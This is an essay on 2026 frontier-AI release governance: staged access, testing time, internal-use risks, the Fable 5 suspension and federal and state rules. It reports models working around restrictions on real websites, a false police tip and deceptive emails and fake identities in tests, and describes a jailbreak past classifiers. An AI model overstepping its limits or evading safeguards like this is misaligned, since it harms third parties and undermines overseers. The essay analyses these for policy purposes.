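In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to it, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. A simple gate would have offered only a choice between selling the model to everyone and withholding it.

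None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, so the company made one of its most important release decisions of the year outside its main framework for deciding on releases. The decision reflects well on the company's judgement, but the gap in the policy suggests a weakness in relying on a fixed list of dangers.

Limited access makes sense when the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, because defenders who get it first can repair flaws before attackers can use it to exploit them. Suppose defenders with the model repair 2% of the remaining flaws each day. After a 90-day head start, about 16% (0.98⁹⁰) of the original flaws would remain. If everyone received the model on the first day, attackers could start with all of the original flaws. Withholding the model from everyone would leave the flaws in place until another developer built something similar.

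Each new participant also adds to the risk of misuse under restricted access. If each of 50 organisations has a 1% chance of letting an outsider misuse its access during those 90 days, and the chances are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. With ten organisations, the chance is about 10%. But ten organisations maintain far less of the world's software than 50, and any small project left off the list gets no head start. Deciding who counts as a defender also gives a private company a lot of power, even if it uses that power sensibly.

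By November, Anthropic had turned this emergency arrangement into a regular one. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that apply through a verification programme and explain what they need it for.

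Anthropic now makes two release decisions instead of one. It first decides whether a model is safe to sell with safeguards, and then whether a particular customer can be trusted without some of them. A hospital that wants help with appointment letters can use the model without a credential check, but a vaccine laboratory that needs some safeguards removed has to wait for one.

Fable's wide release depends heavily on its safeguards working. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes a 2024 description of the general design. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models, check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Other classifiers search afterwards for anything that got through. A model that takes little compute scans everything, and a stronger one examines whatever looks suspicious. If someone finds a jailbreak, which is a way to prompt the model into bypassing its protections, staff try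 to block it quickly.

The last two steps are concurrent review. Anthropic can block a user or restrict Fable within minutes, but it cannot retrieve a working attack that someone has already copied from a conversation.

### How long testing takes

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with a later model. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

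Both sides could be right. Software can run ten thousand standard questions overnight, so a company that needed a month for this in 2023 has no reason to take a month now. But the standard questions presumably didn't cover the ability that someone found after two months. Automation shortens standard testing much more than it shortens the search for abilities those tests miss.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and testers have a 10% chance of finding it in each week of open-ended testing. They would find it 57% of the time within eight weeks and 94% within 26. If one model in ten has such an ability and each week of delay costs the company $50 million, extending the tests from one week to eight is worthwhile when an undiscovered ability would do more than about $7.5 billion of harm. Extending them from eight weeks to 26 is worthwhile when the harm would exceed about $25 billion. A pandemic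 or an attack on a national power grid could exceed either figure, while embarrassing answers about politics would do far less harm. On these numbers, a developer should spend months looking for the few worst dangers and much less time on everything else.

For current models, dates are easier to find in the public record than the length of testing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. The company therefore had almost seven weeks in which it could have acted on any worrying findings. The dates do not show how many days METR spent testing, and METR tested an early version of the model. People who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 had complained about the testing of early versions at OpenAI, because a company can change a model after testing ends.

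METR found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Test scores alone can't support a conclusion like this, and METR also used a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that identifying a possible danger in a model takes less time than ruling one out. A few days of tests were enough to conclude that Astra might have Critical abilities. To prove that it didn't, OpenAI would have had to show that neither a more skilled user nor better tools could get more out of the model than its own staff had.

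More frequent testing isn't always better. Anthropic originally required a full round of tests every three months, but found that this pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months, or sooner if a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. A fixed interval suits a frontier developer less well than it suits a bank's scorecard, because the scorecard stays the same until someone changes it, while a developer may train two new models between rounds.

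A useful system card would state how many days each outside tester had, which version they tested, and what changed before release, none of which would reveal a trade secret. A reader could then tell whether "extensive testing" meant four days or four months.

### When release is too late

Every gate described so far controls public release, but developers use a model internally before then. Testers give it tasks, and staff use it to write code, often with fewer restrictions than customers have. Employees' tools may also give it access that no customer could, including to the code that will train the next model. If it deletes files, attacks a website or sabotages an experiment during this period, even a perfect review on launch day would be too late to prevent the damage.

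In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police, whose system marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had released the model the previous autumn, so it had already passed its release gate, but nobody had properly reviewed what it could access during testing.

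OpenAI had an intrusion incident in July 2026 that raises the same objection to treating the launch as the main checkpoint.

Interim limits fit this problem better than moving the whole gate earlier, which can't solve it because reviewers have to run a model to learn what it does. A developer can test a model on copies of websites, give it no passwords that work elsewhere, log every action and have someone read the logs the same day. This makes the tests less realistic, but the false murder tip to the police site went unnoticed for two months, which shows why realistic tests need someone watching them.

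The companies have started to gate internal use of their new models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on review before internal deployment, automated monitoring of internal use, and blocking measures such as isolated test environments and checks on code changes. As the previous section described, OpenAI now requires new models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely.

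Anthropic's published deadlines are looser. If the company determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than the models it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Employees can keep using the model in the meantime, so the review runs alongside internal deployment. Anthropic considers internal use the most likely to allow serious sabotage in the near term.

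In November, Amodei announced a partial remedy. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei suggested that the industry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If Anthropic counted the 30 days for its analysis from the end of training, the model could work on its successor for 16 days before the analysis was due. A two-week wait is better than none, but it would be more convincing if the model also had to pass a test at the end.

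Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it better against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei's decision applied to training, which comes before release, although the headline on Nolan's article called it a pause on release. Delaying training also postpones risks that can arise before release, such as the model being stolen or acting on websites. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, so investors did not appear to be alarmed by the delay.

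### A threshold that is hard to see

A gate on internal use needs a trigger, and the trigger for automated research has proved very hard to measure. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, the effective computing power behind a model normally grows ninefold each year, so at double speed it would make two years' progress in one and grow 81-fold (9²).

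METR studied the pace of AI progress at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models were improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. But the estimated multiple of the earlier pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. In the policy's example, 1.1 would mean an 11-fold gain in a year and 2.9 a gain of nearly 600-fold. A rule to stop at 2 is of little use when the estimate could fall anywhere in that range.

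The same problem affected Anthropic's August report, which put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

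METR published this outside review on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered and four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, part of the next generation of models. The review is still useful for later decisions, but it came too late to prevent anyone from using the July models in July.

On 9 November Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day it told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, and acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements arrive late. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

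Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. It is less clear whether the requirement applies when the company has crossed the threshold but no particular model has. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. The obvious reading of the rule's spirit is that the requirement should apply, and Anthropic would lose little by confirming this.

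### Would these reviewers count as independent in a bank?

American bank supervisors judge effective challenge by incentives, competence and influence. METR does well on the first two. It agreed to evaluate Mythos 5.2 without pay, whereas a bank's validator draws a salary from the bank, and its staff specialise in the questions that Anthropic needed answered.

A validator can normally see the whole model, but METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers could not check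 whether the missing evidence supported those conclusions.

Anthropic could also edit METR's summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card, though METR approved the final text. The findings may be honest, but readers can't know what an unedited version would have contained. JPMorgan's task force had a similar difficulty when it reported on the company's own chief executive.

METR's main weakness is its lack of influence. A bank can give its validators the authority to restrict or reject a model. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment and lets them publish their disagreements, but it does not let them delay anything. The company says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later. Earlier reviews would be a substantial improvement even without a veto, because directors would at least read the criticism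 before the launch.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, interprets the policy, oversees how the company carries it out and proposes changes to it. A bank would normally divide these jobs among several people and have auditors check the result. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a report on time without assessing whether they should have signed it.

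The Risk Report also contains a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". An AI system may well find errors that people miss, but a bank would not count a credit model's review of its own validation as effective challenge. Anthropic also warns in its policy that capable models might manipulate the evidence about their safety.

Employees often know the most about a model, so how a company treats them matters. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

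The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The dispute is hard to judge without seeing what the researchers sent and what they had permission to send. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets from theft, and a bank would also discipline a validator who passed confidential material to outsiders without authority. But an evaluator with limited access depends on employees to tell it where to look. If staff cannot tell which answers might get them fired, they will give shorter answers. This can happen even if the dismissals were fair.

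Anthropic's policy bars retaliation against staff who report breaches of it, and requires that any non-disparagement clause in an employee's contract leave that person free to raise safety concerns in public. These rules would not settle a dispute over confidential documents in which the employee says the disclosure was part of the work and the company says it went too far.

Companies could prevent many such disputes by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what staff may show the evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases. They could also give evaluators direct access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, and wants the law to require them. If an embedded evaluator can read the test logs, no researcher has to risk a job by describing them. The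 arrangement is still voluntary, though, so Anthropic can end it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

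## US government review of frontier models in 2026

In 2026, no federal agency routinely examined American AI companies the way bank examiners examine banks, but the government still intervened in their releases. In June, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit models for review before release, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to release its next model in stages.

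### From testing agreements to an executive order

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing some frontier models under voluntary agreements with major developers. It checks them before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says this testing began under the Biden administration. In May 2026 several more companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

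Early that month the White House was considering an executive order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes options that included a formal government review of every new model. Some officials preferred a system that would let the government see models first but not block them.

The draft executive order that reached Trump in late May gave the government access to frontier models for up to 90 days before wider release. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump postponed the signing after the White House had invited technology executives to it, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

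On 2 June the president signed a nearly identical order in private, with 30 days instead of 90. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design a voluntary review within 60 days. It also bars using the section on that review to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

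The length of the review window matters if reviewers find more as they keep looking. The previous section assumed a 10% chance of finding a hidden dangerous ability in each week of open-ended testing. At that rate, reviewers would have a 19% chance of finding it in 14 days, 36% in 30 days and 74% in 90 days. If one model in ten has such an ability and each week of delay costs $50 million, extending the review from 30 to 90 days is worthwhile when an undiscovered ability would do more than about $11 billion of harm. Some cyberattacks could do that much damage, so the longer window could have been justified. But it could also have used up a leading company's head start over its competitors.

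### Fable 5, withdrawn three days after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. The two shared an underlying model, as did the later 5.2 versions. Fable was for general use, and Mythos went to a few partners working on cyberdefence.

The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

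At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the government. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

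Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat the test. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

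If Anthropic is right, the government suspended Fable over an ability that users could get from competitors' models. A suspension could still have been reasonable for the few days officials should need to compare Fable with those models, but Fable was unavailable for 19 days.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactive work on security problems. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests.

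Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. If 100 of every million requests were malicious, and the classifier blocked 99% of those and 2% of the rest, it would block about 200 harmless requests for every malicious one. The older model still answers those harmless requests, so the mistakes disrupt users much less than a complete suspension would.

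The same arrangement could have served as an interim limit on 12 June. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 while officials studied Amazon's report, and a translator or a biology student could have kept using Fable. An export control was a poor tool for this because it restricts access by nationality rather than by what people ask the model to do. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the control would have cut off a Canadian hospital while letting an American criminal keep using the model.

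The government also had not published a standard for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough, nobody could release a frontier model, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. This is persuasive, since a test that every model fails can't be used to identify the dangerous ones.

Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale with four questions:

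- How much more can the user do than with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does the technique work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Amazon's technique would score very low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison is correct. An AI company shouldn't have the final say on the scale used to decide whether its own product stays on sale, but a government could adopt the questions and set its own cut-offs.

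### GPT-5.6, limited before release

On 25 June Axios reported that two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before, and wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model.

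OpenAI started a limited preview on 26 June. It reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its largest model, Sol, could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI had also run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 chip.

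The preview also covered two smaller models. OpenAI described one of them, Terra, as comparable to GPT-5.5, which was already public. All three models in the preview had improved at cyber tasks, so checking Terra may also have been justified, but the case for withholding it was weaker than for Sol.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Within two weeks, the US government had therefore used both a withdrawal after release and a kind of gate before release.

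| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export control directive | Request from White House offices |
| Legal force | Binding | None |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | A small group of trusted partners |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |

The staged release of GPT-5.6 was less disruptive because customers had not yet built anything on it, whereas Anthropic's customers lost a working product on a Friday evening with no warning. The staged release also let OpenAI keep testing its safeguards with real users.

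Holding Fable back for another month might not have revealed Amazon's technique, since thousands of hours of testing had already missed it. A government therefore needs a way to act after release, even if it reviews models beforehand. Ideally, it would have an option between doing nothing and switching the model off.

### How a model comes to be covered

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework that the June order called for. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said they met the deadline. The White House has not published the text, but the order and accounts from people briefed on the framework describe most of the process.

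A developer finishing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's cyber abilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether it crosses a classified threshold. The director consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

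If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model next, before its wider release.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the time before public release. The order does not limit how long partners have the model to themselves. A developer that submitted its model on 1 September could give it to partners on 1 October. If the partner stage then lasted as long as it did for GPT-5.6, the public would get the model on 14 October.

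The order does not require the developer to wait for approval, and it does not tell officials what to do if they find a serious danger. Strictly speaking, it gives the government access before release but does not create a release gate. To delay a release, the government would have to persuade the developer or use another power, as it did with Fable.

The order's definition of a covered model also concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was bad at hacking would not meet it, although CAISI could still test the model under its own agreements. The August framework may be broader. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, but does not clearly define the last two terms.

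A closed model runs on its developer's servers, while people can download an open one. The framework excludes open models and, according to Axios, explicitly does not restrict them after release. The case for gates would suggest the opposite, since nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. The stronger argument for the exclusion is that a voluntary American process would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its model.

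During the 30 days, the submitted model is to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. This precaution is justified because reviewers have to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do, so their tests can cause harm. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and without important cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and making fake identities on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Mythos was responsible for 17 of them, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

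The framework would also limit employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is correct, the framework would restrict internal deployment, which most release rules ignore. But companies were told to submit models as close to launch as possible, so employees might already have used the model for months before the review.

### Time for defenders and the race with China

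Supporters of limited access want to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. The June order also set up a clearinghouse that could help by coordinating the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. OpenAI objected that restricting GPT-5.6 kept "the best tools" from cyberdefenders and others who needed them.

Both arguments depend on how soon attackers could get an equally capable model elsewhere. If the closest downloadable model is about 180 days behind, a 30-day government review leaves trusted partners and other defenders about 150 days to use the new model first, and a 90-day review leaves them about 90. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, any delay only slows the defenders down.

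The evidence on how far Chinese and open models trail the best American ones is mixed. Soon after the restriction on GPT-5.6, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that open models were six to seven months behind. Epoch's estimate makes a short review easier to defend. It would still make sense to give some defenders access during the government's 30-day review, so that they don't lose about a sixth of the time they have before open models catch up.

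David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, thinks any such restriction endangers America's lead. He wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to favour innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." He had reportedly helped put the ban on mandatory licensing into the June order.

A single 30-day delay is unlikely to decide a race in which the leader is several months ahead, but repeated delays could add up. If a company uses each model to help build the next and can't use a new model during its review, four reviews a year would delay its research by about four months. If its staff can keep using the model, the reviews would delay only its sales. The unclear rule on employees' access could therefore matter more for the race than the length of the review.

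Chinese developers face neither delay. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other tools the administration has considered, including export restrictions and conditions on American companies that host Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, warned that the exemption for open models could help Chinese companies. An American customer who needs a model this month may choose one that is already available, though lower prices had also been drawing customers to Chinese models.

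### Who gets to read the rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline. On 4 August the White House went through it with a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies that weren't invited had to rely on news coverage, and Semafor reported industry concern that these companies might not opt in to a review they knew so little about. A White House official told Axios that even unclassified material was not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone.

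There are good reasons to classify the benchmarks. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that companies could try to game them, and a list of the government's hardest hacking problems would interest foreign spies. But the government could keep the benchmarks secret and still publish the steps of the review, the deadlines, the protections for trade secrets and the procedure for challenging a decision.

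Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours stronger AI rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. The threshold is also classified, so developers may not know beforehand whether their models cross it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, notes that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

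Keeping the review framework secret also favours large developers, which can plan their launches around the review and have staff in Washington to ask about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that wants the framework published. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a guide from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises developers to consider which employees will need security clearances. Clearances are a serious expense for a company with 20 employees, though a routine one for Google.

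The review falls on the leading AI companies. Most smaller companies' models are probably not advanced enough to be covered, so those companies can release them without a 30-day wait. Their main worry is that customers will come to see reviewed models as government-approved and avoid the rest. The choice of trusted partners could matter even more. A security company that gets each new model a month before its competitors can sell a better product, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing these partners.

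Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework. According to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group had asked in August for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the process. The defendants are the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the two White House offices that approached OpenAI. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) names the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, as the Commerce defendant.

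The group also asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up disclosure, but the court appears not to have ruled by early December. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

### Is it voluntary?

The order creates no duty to submit a model and no penalty for refusing. But Levi and colleagues warn that companies refusing review may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other companies' models. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers accept the review, it could become the standard for judging the rest.

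Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". OpenAI's case gives this some support. The company made clear that it disliked the restriction but accepted it as the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Two weeks earlier, the government had shown that it could take a competitor's model off the market on a Friday evening. OpenAI was already working with officials by then, so fear may not have been its main motive. Still, it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

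The arrangement is therefore legally voluntary, but calling it that misrepresents the choice a company faces. It is in some ways worse than an open licence requirement, because a company that is refused a licence can normally ask for reasons and go to court, while one that agrees to a request has no decision to appeal. Several investors and executives told Axios they wanted clear rules for the same reason. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

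Anthropic, which lost the most from the directive, supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases. It wants Congress to set out a process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Such a law could also restrain the government, since officials would have to show that a model met a written standard for blocking it.

### California's SB 53

California took a different approach with SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. The law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

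After release, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

California doesn't test the models or approve their release. A developer can comply by choosing modest safeguards and describing them accurately. If it breaks its own published framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a week's delay costs $50 million, the figure used earlier, that maximum equals the cost of less than four hours of delay.

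SB 53 would probably have done little about Amazon's discovery. It defines critical safety incidents as events such as injuries, loss of control over a model or theft of one, and a jailbreak that exposed a few known software flaws is unlikely to qualify. But the public can read the law and the frameworks it requires. Unlike SB 53, the federal review lets government experts test a model themselves, but outsiders can't see the rules they follow.

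Federal and state rules could work well together, but federal policy has been hostile to state rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws. In September 2026, a Senate draft bill proposed letting the federal government block unsafe models and overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### The bills before Congress

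Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the September draft, none would override stronger state laws.

| | Main approach to release | Status in December 2026 |
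|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | In use; framework unpublished |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework and report; no approval | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and a power to block; no binding federal safety standards | House bill, since revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Senate proposal; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies and a power to block | Discussion draft; not law |

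Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as requiring approval before an advanced model is released. It would therefore gate release, and its effects would depend heavily on how long approval takes and which changes need it. Suppose a developer updates its model six times a year and each approval takes 30 days. If every update needed approval and reviews didn't overlap, the regulator would be reviewing the model for about half the year. Something like the FDA's change control plans would let developers release routine updates without waiting for approval each time.

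A gate before public release would also come too late for accidents during testing or internal use. The SAFE AI Act addresses these more directly by placing government evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator inside a company could see a model misbehave months before anyone applied to release it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

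The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, is probably the proposal described in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published on 19 November. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, so the government would need another arrangement for every model released before then.

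The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the least demanding of the three on safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned", instead of the national security agencies. This would address much of the complaint about the NSA's role. But if officials can block a model without binding standards to guide them, a developer could still have trouble predicting their decision, as Anthropic did in June.

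The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Meanwhile, developers face an unpublished framework and a government that has shown it will use export controls when it isn't satisfied.
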